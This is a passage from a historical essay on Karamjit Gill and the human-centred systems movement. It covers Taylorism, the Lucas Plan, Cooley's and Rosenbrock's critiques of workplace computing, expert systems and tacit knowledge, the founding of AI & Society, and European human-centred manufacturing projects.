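# Karamjit S. Gill and the human-centred systems movement in Britain and Europe

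## The case against Taylorist automation, 1970 to 1981

Karamjit S. Gill, professor emeritus at the University of Brighton, is the founding editor of *AI & Society*, a journal on technology and its social effects. He belongs to the human-centred systems movement, a loose alliance of British and European engineers, trade unionists and researchers who wanted machines that use and extend workers' skill and leave workers in control. The movement's main arguments took shape in British engineering during the 1970s, and Gill first read them in the summer of 1981.

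### Taylorism, deskilling and tacit knowledge

The movement began as opposition to Taylorism, the "scientific management" of the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor. As a foreman at a Pennsylvania steel plant, Taylor was startled by how inconsistently the machine operatives worked, and he blamed the craftsman's habit of deciding for himself how to do a job. According to Thorne's *Shaping digital futures in work and society*, Taylor's remedy was to measure each task, break it into small standard steps and have managers enforce the standard. Planning moved to the office. Cooley's *Human Centred Systems* (1987) quotes Taylor as saying that the workman is told "minutely just what he is to do", and that any improvement the workman makes on his instructions is fatal to success.

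The best single source for the movement's early arguments is an article by Mike Cooley, an Irish-born design engineer and trade unionist. It appeared in the first volume of *AI & Society*, but it restates work that he and others had published during the 1970s.

Harry Braverman, an American coppersmith turned publisher, built a general theory on Taylor's example in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that an employer who buys a worker's time still has to get work out of it, and that a craftsman who alone knows how to do a job also controls how fast it goes. Managers therefore collect that knowledge in a planning department and hand back instructions, which Braverman called the separation of conception from execution. Splitting a skilled job into parts also saves money, because the firm needs to pay the skilled rate only for the parts that are still difficult. Braverman took this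 point from Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating machines. The worker ends up with less skill and less discretion, a result usually called deskilling, which Braverman expected to spread from workshops to offices.

Cooley cites Braverman for the view that the present way of applying technology inevitably leads to deskilling. Cooley must mean that employers' habits make this inevitable, because the second half of his article describes machines that would have the opposite effect.

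The movement's other main idea was tacit knowledge, which people show in skilled practice but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he pointed out that people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how. Similarly, a lathe operator can hear the pitch of a cut change and ease the tool before it damages the surface, but would struggle to write down the rule.

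There is some tension between Braverman and Polanyi. If managers can extract the craftsman's knowledge, it wasn't very tacit; if they can't, Taylorism should fail. Cooley's answer was that firms extract the part that fits into rules, build the system around it, and treat everything else as a disturbance to keep out. The workers then lose the practice that kept their judgement sharp, and the firm loses the people who could have coped with the unexpected. Engineers usually call a design good if it reduces uncertainty, so they minimise human intervention. Cooley thought this made systems less robust, because robustness depends partly on the human ability to handle uncertainty.

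### The Lucas Plan

These ideas had their first large public airing in an industrial dispute at Lucas Aerospace, Europe's largest designer and manufacturer of aircraft systems. About half of the company's output was military. McLoughlin (2017), in *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry*, traces the dispute to company mergers that the Labour government had promoted in the 1960s, which the workers blamed for some 5,000 redundancies between 1970 and 1975. Ordinary union bargaining was little help. Phil Asquith, a steward at the Burnley factory, told Thorne that Lucas had nine manual unions and three staff unions, and that stewards in a dispute had to go through the procedures of every union at their site. From 1969, shop stewards from the different factories met as an unofficial joint committee, or "combine". Cooley, who worked at the Willesden site in London, became one of its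 leading figures.

In November 1974 a deputation of thirty-three stewards went to ask Tony Benn, the industry secretary, about nationalisation. Benn said he lacked the power to include Lucas, and by Asquith's account told them to audit their skills and machine tools and think about what else they could make. The committee wrote to 180 academics asking for ideas and got three replies. Stewards also sent members a questionnaire on what each plant could do and what it might make instead, and the answers yielded ideas for about 150 products.

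In January 1976, the Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee launched its *Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Steward Committee Corporate Plan* (1976), about 200 pages long, in the upstairs room of a Fleet Street pub. Its stated aims were to protect members' right to work if aerospace shrank further and to include products that would be "socially useful to the community at large". Examples were kidney dialysis machines, a mobility cart for children with spina bifida, a heat pump for homes, and a bus that could also run on railway lines. The stewards wanted production that wasted no energy, kept people employed instead of replacing them with equipment, and used the imagination of whoever did the work. They meant to question both the products and "the way in which we work upon them", and this second concern links the plan to the case against Taylorism.

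Management rejected the Plan within about three months. It denied that military aircraft lacked social utility and referred the stewards to the local consultative machinery. Benn had moved to the Department of Energy, and the ministers now responsible, Gerald Kaufman and Les Huckfield, told the committee to go through the recognised unions. The unions' confederation replied in 1978 that its constitution had no provision for recognising combine committees. A Conservative government with no interest in the idea took office the next year. Lucas backed only one of the products, the heat pump, matching a government grant to try it out. The company also got rid of Cooley.

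Thorne calls the Plan a partial success in saving jobs, because management proposed 2,000 redundancies in 1977 and only 100 jobs went. But others were also pressing the company. McLoughlin found that the confederation was negotiating with Lucas without the shop stewards' committee behind the Plan and claimed credit for a new factory in Liverpool, and that ministers had told management of their concern about redundancies. Nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the Plan. On the products, McLoughlin gives most weight to a 1982 review by Grahame Thompson in *Marxism Today*. Thompson accepted that the prototypes would work and might do some good, but objected that this did not show anyone could make them profitable.

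In *Architect or Bee?*, an editorial honouring Cooley, Gill (2016) calls Cooley the architect of the Lucas Plan and the Plan the foundation of the British human-centred movement. Gill was writing as a participant and a close colleague. The first claim gives Cooley too much credit, because stewards compiled the Plan from questionnaires across more than a dozen factories. The second is fair as a claim about ideas but much weaker as one about working practice, because Lucas never tried the proposals for redesigning jobs. Dave Elliott, who co-wrote the standard history of the Plan, told Thorne that nobody therefore knows how those proposals would have worked out.

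In *Architect or Bee?* (1980), Cooley wrote that workers under Taylorism could not develop the self-confidence to shape society. A review on Counterfire, a British socialist website, observes that the Lucas workers had just shown that self-confidence. Thorne's interviews suggest, however, that the workers with the most Taylorised jobs took the least part in the Plan. Jim Brown, a training officer at the Bradford site, recalled that it "passed over the heads of most people" apart from senior staff who already controlled their own work. The winders who made tiny electric motors there did not know that the motors went into cruise missiles until Brown showed them a film. Their limited involvement fits Cooley's theory, but it also suggests that a movement based on the theory would be hard to organise.

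### Computers in the drawing office

Cooley was a designer by trade, and his most original argument concerned computer-aided design (CAD), in which a designer draws and calculates at a screen instead of a drawing board. He had been making this argument since a 1972 booklet for his union, the AUEW. Taylorism, he said, had at first made office work more interesting, because managers moved the thinking there from the shop floor. Designers came to believe they were safe. But a computer was expensive, and an employer who had bought one would want it running all the time, so the machine would begin to set the pace of work. Managers would then have a reason to split design into routine tasks and time each one, as they had done with machinists. Babbage had seen this possibility long before, when he wrote that the division of labour works as well on mental operations as on mechanical ones.

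Supporters of CAD had a good reply in the "man-computer symbiosis" that the American psychologist J.C.R. Licklider had proposed in 1960, in which the machine would take the drudgery and leave people the creative part. Cooley answered that this repeated Taylor's division of labour. Somebody would have to decide in advance which parts of a design were creative. In practice a designer looks at some calculations, changes her mind about the problem, and asks for different ones, and much of the skill lies in knowing when to stop and judge. Cooley did not object to partnership with computers as such, and he uses "symbiotic" as a term of praise in the same article, but he wanted the person to decide when the machine comes in.

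Cooley's best-known example is HARNESS, a software package for architects. It treated a building as a communication route and let the architect arrange only its stock of ready-made elements along that route on the screen. Cooley compared this to an elaborate Lego set. He took the title of his book from a passage in *Capital*, where Marx wrote that a bee builds cells that would shame many an architect, but even the worst architect raises the building in imagination before raising it in reality. An architect who can only place pre-set elements has lost the stage of imagining the building, which Marx thought distinctively human.

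HARNESS is a vivid example, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the computer. It was part of a government programme for building hospitals out of interchangeable standard departments. IBI Group's *Celebrating 70 Years of the NHS*, an architecture firm's history, reports that up to seventy such hospitals might have been built if not for the 1973 oil crisis. An obituary of the programme's head in The Independent called the programme innovative but too expensive. Health officials wanted standard departments because they saved planning effort, and an architect working for them with pencil and paper would also have had few choices. Cooley partly conceded this when he called for research into whether the trouble lay in CAD itself or in the way employers used it.

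The evidence he did have was thin, an anecdote about what employers believed. Architects from a local authority had told a British Computer Society meeting that colleagues who spent two or three years on such systems had trouble finding normal design work because employers assumed they had lost their skill.

His figures on strain are worse:

- Cooley wrote that an engineer's design efficiency at a screen falls by 30 to 40% in the first hour and by 70 to 80% in the second. His source is a single paper by A. Bernholz at a 1973 conference in Eindhoven, and he does not say how many engineers took part or how anyone measured "design efficiency". If losses of that size were general, no firm could have kept designers at screens all day, and firms have done so for decades.
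- He also wrote that the AUEW had found cases where the computer forced up the rate of decision-making by "approximately 1900", presumably per cent. He gives no reference for this at all.

Working at a 1970s display may well have been exhausting. These numbers do not establish how exhausting.

Cooley's doctoral research reached a much more cautious conclusion than the article, and probably one closer to what anyone could have known at the time. His thesis on CAD and designers, completed at North East London Polytechnic in March 1981, tested the hypothesis that CAD would bring designers the same kinds of technical and occupational problems that skilled manual workers had met. According to SETU, an Irish university with a Cooley archive, he concluded that the findings "tended to support" this hypothesis, and that some problems of Taylorist work were beginning to be evident in design.

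### Rosenbrock's two paths

Howard Rosenbrock reached a similar position through engineering. According to *Howard Rosenbrock*, a short biography from the IEEE Control Systems Society, he took the chair of control engineering at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology (UMIST) in 1966, founded its Control Systems Centre, and stepped down as head in 1979 to work on the social effects of automation.

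Control engineers design devices that keep a process steady, for instance by regulating the temperature and pressure in a chemical plant. The hard cases have several inputs and outputs, so that opening one valve changes both the temperature and the pressure. Rosenbrock saw two ways to use a computer in these cases.

One approach was to "subdivide and codify the design process" until it became a sequence of simple choices. The program asks a question, the engineer picks an answer from a list, and the program moves to the next question. Rosenbrock called such a system an automated manual. Its attraction was that someone with less training could do the job. He thought it showed a loss of nerve, a loss of belief in human abilities. There is also a practical risk that once everyone in the office has learned the trade by picking from lists, no one may be able to revise them.

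The alternative was to have the computer show how a proposed system would behave, and leave the engineer to judge it and think of something better. Rosenbrock's own method, the inverse Nyquist array, shows what this involved. Roughly, it goes like this:

1. The engineer describes the plant and a trial controller as a matrix Q(s), whose entries give the effect of each input on each output.
2. The computer calculates the inverse of that matrix across a range of frequencies and plots each diagonal entry as a curve. Each curve stands for one control loop.
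3. Around points on the curve it draws circles. The radius of each is the sum of the sizes of the other entries in that row, so a fat band of circles means that the loop interacts strongly with its neighbours.
4. If the bands stay clear of the origin and of a second critical point, which the feedback gain fixes, the engineer can treat the loops almost as if they were separate, and can read stability from the way the bands circle those points.
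5. If a band is too fat, the engineer changes the controller to reduce the interaction, and looks again.

The computer does the lengthy arithmetic but does not choose the controller. Engineers had drawn simpler plots of this kind on paper for years, so the method built on skill they already had. Cooley notes that Rosenbrock had to rework the underlying mathematics to develop it, which is some support for the claim that a different attitude to the user leads to different technology. But this was a favourable case, because the users were highly trained and a picture could capture most of what mattered in their problem, which is not true of much design work.

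Rosenbrock also worried about what would happen if everyone took the first path without trying the second. He called this the Lushai Hills effect, presumably after the hills on the India-Burma border where he had served in the war. Cooley describes it only briefly, as the process by which people eliminate technical choices they have never examined. In CAD, for example, suppose the two approaches start out about equally promising, and firms invest in automated manuals. The programs improve, colleges teach them, and the older designers retire. When somebody proposes the interactive kind ten years later, it looks slow and costly next to its mature rival, and few people still have the skill to use it. A fair comparison would then favour the manuals, but it would not show which approach would have won with equal backing.

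The trouble with this argument is that it will defend any abandoned idea whatever. Somebody has to build the neglected alternative and see.

### Programming a lathe

The lathe was the obvious place to try, because turning (cutting a rotating piece of metal to shape) had been skilled work for two centuries, and since the war employers had been moving it to numerical control (NC), in which a coded program drives the machine. To make a plain steel pin, for example, a machinist starts with a bar 50 mm in diameter and reduces the first 60 mm of its length to 40 mm in diameter. That means taking 5 mm off the radius, say in two rough cuts of 2 mm and a finishing cut of 1 mm.

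With symbolic NC programming the work goes as follows:

1. A part programmer in an office reads the drawing and decides on the tool, the speed and the order of the cuts.
2. She describes the shape in the programming language. Line L1 runs parallel to the axis at a distance of 20 mm; line L2 crosses it at right angles, 60 mm from the end of the bar.
3. She writes the commands. The tool is to cut along the bar at a radius of 23 mm, return, cut again at 21 mm, then follow L1 until it meets L2 and move out along L2.
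4. A computer converts the commands into tool positions and punches them on a tape.
5. The machinist clamps the bar, loads the tape and starts the lathe. If the tool chatters he will hear it, but the cure is a change to the program, and the program is hers.

Cooley took his alternative, analogic part programming, from David Gossard's 1975 doctoral thesis at MIT. It needs no symbolic description at all:

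1. The machinist sits at a screen that shows the bar, the fixture holding it and the cutting tool.
2. He turns a crank or moves a joystick until the readout puts the tool at a radius of 23 mm, runs it 60 mm along the bar on the screen, and backs it off.
3. He does the same at 21 mm and at 20 mm, and draws the tool out across the shoulder.
4. The system records these movements, and the recording is the program. It can drive the real lathe for the first pin and for every copy.

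Both methods produce the same pin and need someone who knows how to cut metal. In the symbolic method, that person is the programmer, who must also know the programming language, and the machinist's experience goes largely unused. In the analogic method, the machinist plans and makes the cuts, much as he would at a hand-operated lathe. Cooley called this "part programming by doing". He contrasted it with a July 1979 report in the *American Machinist*, which described the ideal numerical control (NC) operator as someone with a mental disability and mentioned a mental age of twelve.

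Symbolic programming was also less reliable than its reputation suggested. *A Dissertation Proposal* (1973), an engineer's plan for an interactive machine shop, reported an average of three attempts before an NC program made a successful part. Most prototype shops still worked by hand, and the main reason given was that the machinist had to be there for the first part. This evidence is limited, but it comes from someone who wanted to automate the shop, and it fits the claim that machinists still held some of the knowledge.

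But a crank attached to a picture doesn't let the machinist feel or hear the cut, so the method keeps his planning but loses part of his touch. It also suits a pin better than, say, a curved aircraft part whose shape comes from an equation, which is more naturally described in symbols. Cooley complained that large corporations and funding bodies had shown no enthusiasm for analogic programming despite its obvious advantages, and he blamed this entirely on politics. He may have been right about some of them. But he offered no comparison of cost, speed or accuracy between the two methods, and without one a manager could reject the idea for reasons that had nothing to do with politics. Rosenbrock's group at UMIST would later take up the lathe as a test case.

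## Gill, expert systems and the founding of AI & Society, 1981 to 1988

Gill came to the movement through *Architect or Bee?*, which he came across at a University of Sussex summer school in 1981, while he was at Brighton Polytechnic (the University of Brighton from 1992). At about that time he launched the Computer Aided Animated Arts Theatre (CAAAT), which combined art, speech, robotics and performance to make interactive tools for children with learning difficulties. A teaching program can take a child through fixed steps and mark the answers, or it can give the child something to make things with. Rosenbrock had put roughly the same choice to the designers of engineering software, and CAAAT's mix of animation and theatre suggests that Gill wanted the second option.

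Most of this account up to 1988 comes from Gill's 2016 editorial on Cooley, a participant's memoir that names many people but is less reliable on dates.

CAAAT led to a research centre at Brighton for Social and Educational Applications of Knowledge Engineering (SEAKE). Knowledge engineering was the new practice of interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into facts and rules a computer could use. Gill named his centre after it, so he began by wanting to put AI to good use, and he never came to oppose it outright.

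His own publications from the 1980s are closely related to education. They include "The Knowledge-Based Machine: Issues of Knowledge Transfer" (1986), "Knowledge and Skill Transfer: New Technology and Issues of Training" (1987) and "Artificial Intelligence and Social Action: Education and Training" (1988). Knowledge transfer between people is a natural subject for a movement worried about deskilling, because a firm that has put an expert's knowledge into a program may stop training successors.

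### Conference, book and journal

SEAKE ran yearly workshops and conferences on "Artificial Intelligence for Society". Gill says that the first was held in 1983, chaired by the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett, and that its proceedings became the book *Artificial Intelligence for Society*, which he edited for Wiley in 1986. *A tribute to Richard Ennals*, from the journal's founding editorial team, mentions a conference of the same name in 1985, which may have been a later one in the series.

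The book looks more like a product of the later meeting. Richard Ennals, who worked at Imperial College and in the Alvey Directorate, which ran Britain's advanced computing programme, contributed a proposal for a "Strategic Health Initiative". The title plays on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence plan that President Reagan announced in 1983 and that got its official name in 1984. Ennals wanted the same concentration of effort on health care. He argued that better health services and a better-trained workforce would both bring considerable financial benefits. He also thought researchers prefer to work on projects they believe in, and he wanted the initiative to draw on that idealism. He was making the same case to computer scientists that the Lucas stewards had made for socially useful products.

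Gill spent 1985-86 on sabbatical with Cooley at the Greater London Enterprise Board (GLEB), the investment arm of the Greater London Council. Gill writes that Ken Livingstone, then leader of the council, brought Cooley there in 1981. He calls Livingstone "the first Labour Mayor of London", but London had no elected mayor until 2000. Cooley used the post to set up Technology Networks, which linked universities, unions and community groups. He introduced Gill to Rosenbrock and to several Danish and German researchers on factory work, and he sponsored a research trip to the United States.

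On that trip Gill met Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who was AI's best-known critic from inside the field. Weizenbaum referred him to others, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the historian David Noble, the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Gill says the idea for a journal took shape at a seminar he gave at the MIT Media Lab, and that Weizenbaum and Minsky both supported basing it in Europe. Minsky's support is a little surprising, since he was among the most confident believers in thinking machines.

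Gill wanted to call the journal *Knowledge and Society*. He and Cooley offered it to several publishers, and Springer accepted it. Jamie Cameron, who had been at Wiley when it published Gill's book, was setting up Springer's London office and suggested the title *AI & Society*.

Gill dates the launch to July 1986, but the first issue came out a year later. The library record for *AI & society* (1987) gives the first printed issue as volume 1, number 1, for July to September 1987. The contents of *AI & Society, Volume 2, 1988* begin in January 1988, which leaves room for two quarterly issues in the second half of 1987. Springer may have agreed to the journal in July 1986, or Gill may have had the month right and the year wrong. Ennals (1987) took the Lucas phrase for the title of his article *Socially useful artificial intelligence* in the first issue.

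### Can a program hold what an expert knows?

Gill's circle brought the movement a new target. Expert systems, the most commercial form of AI in the 1980s, promised to do to doctors and engineers what numerical control had done to machinists. Knowledge engineers built one roughly like this:

1. The engineer interviews a specialist about real cases and writes down rules. One from MYCIN, a Stanford system of the 1970s for diagnosing infections, ran approximately: if the infection is in the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the likely point of entry is the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.
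2. A second program, the inference engine, chains such rules together to reach a conclusion.
3. The engineer runs the system on old cases and compares its answers with the specialist's.
4. Where they differ, the engineer asks the specialist what is missing, and changes the rules.

The interviews were the slow part, because specialists often could not say how they had reached a conclusion. Knowledge engineers called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence sponsored a week-long meeting on the problem at Banff, in Canada, which produced the *Proceedings of the Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems Workshop* (1986). Satinder Gill (2023), in *Why thinking about the tacit is key for shaping our AI futures*, recalls a "zealous mission" to get tacit knowledge out of experts' heads, in which people came to treat this valuable human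 quality as an obstruction. She had been at the early Brighton meetings and wrote for the journal in 1988.

Dreyfus argued that the extraction could not work. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how people acquire a skill. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a set speed. With experience she stops consulting them, and eventually she sees what to do without them. If a knowledge engineer then presses her for her rules, she will recite the ones she learned as a beginner, and a program built on them will apply them faster than a beginner would but with no more skill.

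Weizenbaum raised a different objection in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He allowed that computers might one day make psychiatric or legal decisions, but argued that people should still not hand such decisions over to them. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was alarmed by how readily people confided in it.

These objections need different evidence. A good enough expert system would refute Dreyfus's objection, at least in its own field, but not Weizenbaum's. Cooley did not separate the two when he wrote that intuition, imagination and the rest "cannot or should not" go into a rule base.

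By the late 1980s, the evidence on what AI could do was mixed. In a 1979 test on ten cases of meningitis, independent specialists judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, and none of the five Stanford faculty members they also assessed did better. Rules could therefore capture a good deal of expertise in a narrow field, although hospitals never used MYCIN routinely. Other work in AI had produced less. *Technology transfer and the evolution of knowledge engineering*, published in 1987, conceded that no foreseeable product would be as intelligent as a rabbit and that most branches of AI had not yet produced anything to sell.

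Some builders of expert systems accepted the point about tacit knowledge but kept building them. In *Embedding expert systems in semi-formal domains*, a thesis at the London School of Economics, Whitley counted tacit knowledge among the limits on constructing and using a knowledge base, then built a set of programming tools to work around those limits. Gill's circle had practical problems too. According to the tribute to Ennals, the journal's founders set up an "AI For Society Club" to apply AI to social problems, but it ran into gaps in understanding between AI specialists and ordinary citizens.

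### The core and what surrounds it

Cooley proposed building expert systems that cover only part of expertise. He drew this part as a small area inside a larger one. The inner area holds the facts of the domain, which can form a rule-based "core". The outer area is expertise as a whole, including tacit knowledge, rules of thumb, fuzzy reasoning, intuition and imagination. The program handles the core and the person supplies the rest, and the two interact constantly.

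A second diagram showed a scale running from data through information, knowledge and wisdom to action. In the version that Satinder Gill reprints, the data end is associated with calculation and noise, and the wisdom end with judgement and signal. Cooley thought designers should concentrate on the wisdom end.

This leaves designers to decide where the core ends. Cooley put rules of thumb and fuzzy reasoning outside it, but knowledge engineers had learned to encode both. MYCIN's 0.7, for example, is a rough measure of an expert's confidence in a rule of thumb. If the core is whatever rules can currently capture, it will grow, and the human share will shrink without anyone deciding that it should.

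GLEB's medical expert system was the main attempt to apply the model. Cooley wanted it to spread specialist knowledge from a small elite of hospital consultants to general practitioners and the community, and to make its assumptions visible to the GP. He also wanted it to show doctor and patient a range of treatments instead of a single recommendation, which he saw as an escape from Taylor's "one best way".

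Cooley gave no sample consultation, but an invented one shows what the aims would mean. Suppose a woman of sixty-five comes in with a painful knee:

- A conventional system takes her age, symptoms and X-ray result, and prints "refer for surgery". The GP can follow the advice or ignore it.
- A system on Cooley's plan takes the same facts and reaches the same diagnosis, since that part belongs to the core. It then shows the GP what the surgical recommendation rests on, for instance an assumption that relief from pain matters more than a long recovery.
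- It also sets out exercise, drugs and surgery on the screen, with the likely results of each, where the patient can see them.
- She says that she looks after her husband and cannot be laid up for weeks. The GP has noticed that she walked in more easily than the X-ray would suggest. Neither fact is in the database, and together they settle on exercise for now.

The design answers Weizenbaum fairly well, because people still make the decision. Its openness was less distinctive, because Donald Michie, research director of the Turing Institute in Glasgow and a leading advocate of expert systems, also insisted that a system must give reasons for its conclusions as well as match the expert's decisions. Cooley added the choice of treatments and the patient's place in front of the screen.

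Whoever compiles the list of treatments still has considerable power, because a treatment missing from it will probably not be discussed. Showing the system's assumptions helps only if the GP has time to read them during a short appointment. The idea of a system that, in Cooley's words, "enforces a dialogue" is also somewhat odd. These questions need a trial, and in 1987 Cooley could report only that work was proceeding. He also briefly described a companion project, an interactive video disc that would build on the knowledge and culture of ethnic minorities instead of issuing "commands".

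He hoped such systems would eventually be used in factories, because a skilled worker is as much an expert as a doctor or a lawyer.

### Two meanings of symbiosis

The core model revives a difficulty in Cooley's criticism of computer-aided design. He had rejected as Taylorist Licklider's kind of symbiosis, in which people do the creative work and the machine does the rest, yet he also used "symbiotic" as praise. In his 2016 editorial, Gill defines Cooley's symbiosis as a "collaboration of human judgement and the calculation capacity of the machine", which sounds very like the division Cooley had rejected.

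Much of the conflict goes away once it is clear who divides the work. For example, an engineer designing a bracket might use software that fixes the stages in advance. She sketches a shape, the computer works out the stresses, and she picks from the versions that passed. Alternatively, she might sketch, ask for the stresses at one corner, see that the whole shape is wrong, and start again with a different idea. The computer does all the arithmetic in both cases. In the first, somebody else has decided where her judgement belongs, as Taylor's planning department did for the machinist, while in the second she decides as she goes. Cooley's objection applies to the first case and his praise to the second, so on that reading he is consistent.

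Gill's formula misses this distinction because it describes both offices equally well. It also implies that calculation involves no judgement. Someone had to decide which loads the stress program would consider and what margin of safety counted as a pass, and the engineer may never learn what they chose. The visible assumptions in the medical system matter so much because, without them, the doctor's judgement would rest on judgements a programmer had already made.

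So the two positions can be reconciled as a claim about control, but not as a rule for dividing tasks between humans and machines. Even control may not be enough, since a clerk may have full control of a program that serves a purpose she had no part in choosing. *Notes towards a definition of human-centred computing* (1994), published in Gill's own journal, criticised current uses of "human-centred" as unclear and contradictory, and argued that none of social usefulness, collaborative working or human controllability could support the idea. It proposed starting from human action, which involves the goals people choose as well as the way they work.

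### The Swedish network

British writers had mostly asserted that some knowledge cannot be reduced to rules, while researchers in Sweden were studying how such knowledge worked in particular jobs. The leading Swedish figures were Bo Göranzon and Ingela Josefson. Gill recalls that they visited him in Brighton because of the attention to tacit knowledge in the journal and in *Artificial Intelligence for Society*.

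The book is more likely to have been the attraction, since the contact seems to predate the journal. Göranzon and Josefson edited *Knowledge, skill, and artificial intelligence* (1988) from the proceedings of a London conference held in March 1987, four months before the journal's first issue, and Gill and Cooley both have chapters in it. The Swedes also didn't need Brighton to raise the subject. Andersson, Elzinga and colleagues (1988) describe a panel debate on the subject from May 1986 in *Datorer och kunskap* ("Computers and knowledge"), a Gothenburg University report that Göranzon co-wrote.

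The London volume is about how far anyone can draw out an expert's knowledge, and how people can develop and keep skill as work becomes more abstract. It addresses both questions through case studies, including Josefson's of nurses and Maja-Lisa Perby's of local weather forecasters. Gill's chapter is on education and training. In their *Introduction*, Göranzon and Josefson contrast two Japanese studies of the future. The first, from 1972, predicted that education would have produced a "computer mind" by 1985. The second, from 1985, gave an example of what long use of computers does to people's confidence in their own actions. Cooley had the same worry about designers working at screens, and the volume extended it to professions outside design.

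The largest gathering was a conference on culture, language and artificial intelligence, which the Swedish Center for Working Life held in Stockholm in May and June 1988 for more than 300 people. According to the preface to *Skill and Education*, one of the books that followed, the participants came from technology, philosophy, literature, linguistics and the social sciences, and the conference grew out of a project on AI and the professions within the European Commission's COST 13 programme. Gill, Cooley, Dreyfus and Ennals all took part.

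Later that year Göranzon wrote the editorial for an issue of *AI & Society* that included Rosenbrock on engineering as an art and the Norwegian philosopher Kjell Johannessen on "Rule Following and Tacit Knowledge". Johannessen drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose argument about rules gave the movement a better reason for "cannot" than Cooley had offered. Suppose a medical rule recommends surgery if the pain is severe. Someone has to decide what counts as severe. A further rule might define it as pain that wakes the patient at night, but then someone has to decide whether a restless sleeper qualifies, and so on. No rule can settle all its own applications, so at some point the doctor has to rely on judgment she has picked up from cases and colleagues.

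This counts heavily against a machine that has only rules. It has much less force against one that could learn from cases too.

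## Human-centred factories and the European programmes, 1981 to 1996

By 1981 Rosenbrock had decided to build the kind of technology he accused engineers of neglecting, and that year he wrote a proposal for "a flexible manufacturing system in which operators are not subordinate to machines". A flexible manufacturing system (FMS) is a group of computer-controlled machine tools, linked by automatic handling, that can switch quickly from making one part to making another.

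### The lathe at UMIST

FMS threatened craftsmen where they were strongest, in small-batch production. A factory that makes small batches has to keep resetting its machines, which takes skill. *Craft skills in flexible manufacturing systems* (Scott, 1987) quotes an estimate that three-quarters of all engineering components came in batches of fewer than fifty. Managers hoped software would replace this skill and bring the economies of mass production to small batches.

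The British research councils for engineering and for social science jointly backed Rosenbrock's project, which had a steering committee by July 1982. His earlier software for control engineers had not started from a principle because he and his colleagues meant to use it themselves, but the users of the new system would be machinists. Martin Corbett, a psychologist, worked on the link between the operator and a CNC lathe, a lathe whose cutting program runs on its own computer. Some of his design criteria treated the operator as a component of the system, for example whether he could see what he needed in time to act, while others treated the system as the operator's surroundings and dealt with what it would be like to work in them.

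Corbett and the engineers fell out over what they called the blank table. For each cut, someone has to choose how fast the bar turns, how fast the tool advances and how deep it goes. Roughly, the question was whether the computer should calculate these numbers and give the machinist a completed table to correct, or give him an empty one to fill in. A completed table saves time and still lets him change any number. But on a busy afternoon he will probably accept most of them, and a recruit who has always accepted them won't know which to change. An empty table keeps the skill in use, though filling it in becomes somewhat tedious by the tenth steel pin.

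Lisl Klein, a social scientist involved in the project, found that the engineers had joined it specifically to counter Taylorism. Even so, it was unclear who should do what and when, which she called a problem of phasing. A psychologist can say little about a job until there is a machine to work at, and by then the engineers have fixed many of the features that matter. She thought engineers and social scientists could collaborate best during prototyping, simulation and the systematic testing of alternatives.

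Rosenbrock also saw that it would be hard to learn much by inviting machinists into a laboratory, for reasons that Rauner, Rasmussen and Corbett (1988) list in *The Social Shaping of Technology and Work*. The workers would know less about the specification than the engineers did, the laboratory would have no realistic pay system or pressure of work, and people might behave differently because researchers were watching them. The UMIST project produced lathe software and experience of designing across disciplines, but it could not show what a factory would do with either.

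### ESPRIT project 1217

The next attempt did reach factories. From about 1986 to 1989, ESPRIT, the European Community's information technology research programme, funded a project called "Human-centred CIM Systems". Computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) links design, planning and production through shared computers, and its strongest advocates wanted as few people as possible between the drawing and the finished part. Cooley put the Community's funding at £3.8 million over three years. GLEB, where he worked, led nine partners in three countries. Danish teams were to design the CAD system, German partners the planning software and British partners the control of manufacture.

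CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists the project as record 1475 without its ESPRIT number, 1217. The record can safely be identified as project 1217 because the coordinator's London postcode fits GLEB's office and the demonstration sites match those in the partners' account of the project.

The Danes and Germans had their own traditions. Scandinavian unions had taken part in computer design since the early 1970s, when the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard helped the Iron and Metal Workers' Union study the systems employers were planning. Later agreements gave workers' representatives a right to information about new technology. In the UTOPIA project, from 1981 to 1985, Swedish and Danish researchers worked with the Nordic graphic workers' union on tools for laying out newspaper pages, and typographers tried out the ideas on cardboard mock-ups.

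Since 1974, the West German government had funded experiments in redesigning jobs through its programme on the humanisation of work. German researchers particularly favoured the "production island", a group of workers who have the machines to make a whole family of parts and who do much of their own planning.

Rauner and colleagues worked out how to design for such a workshop. They graded jobs on six dimensions, each running from 5, the most restrictive, to 0, the freest:

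| Dimension | Grade 5 | Grade 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The program sets the rhythm | The workshop organises its own time and helps plan production |
| Movement | The worker stays in one place | The worker moves around the shop floor and beyond |
| Social relations | The job needs no contact with others | Workers cooperate as equals, formally and informally |
| Responsibility | A higher department controls everything through the technology | The group largely controls itself |
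| Qualification | The job needs only eye and hand | The worker plans and carries out complex tasks |
| Stress | Others decide the pressure | Workers share fully in decisions about it |

The team would then write a scenario of a factory at grade 0, so that engineers unfamiliar with social science could picture the goal, and discuss it with future users over several years. The grades need to be read together, because when a machinist gains responsibility for delivery dates but no say over how much work arrives, the grade falls on one row and rises on another.

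Rauner and colleagues conceded that human-centredness was "ultimately a subjective concept". They wanted the people affected to help define it, but expected them to disagree. They also acknowledged that nobody can judge whether a technology is humane until it exists, which is Klein's phasing problem.

According to CORDIS, the partners built a prototype for small and medium-sized batches, running on personal computers across a factory network and using existing software wherever possible. They demonstrated it at three sites:

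- At Rolls-Royce's Leavesden plant, they set up a turning cell with several turning machines, overhead gantries to move the work, and a cell controller.
- BICC, a British cable and electrical company, developed a small cell making electrical connectors at the Selectro factory near Portsmouth.
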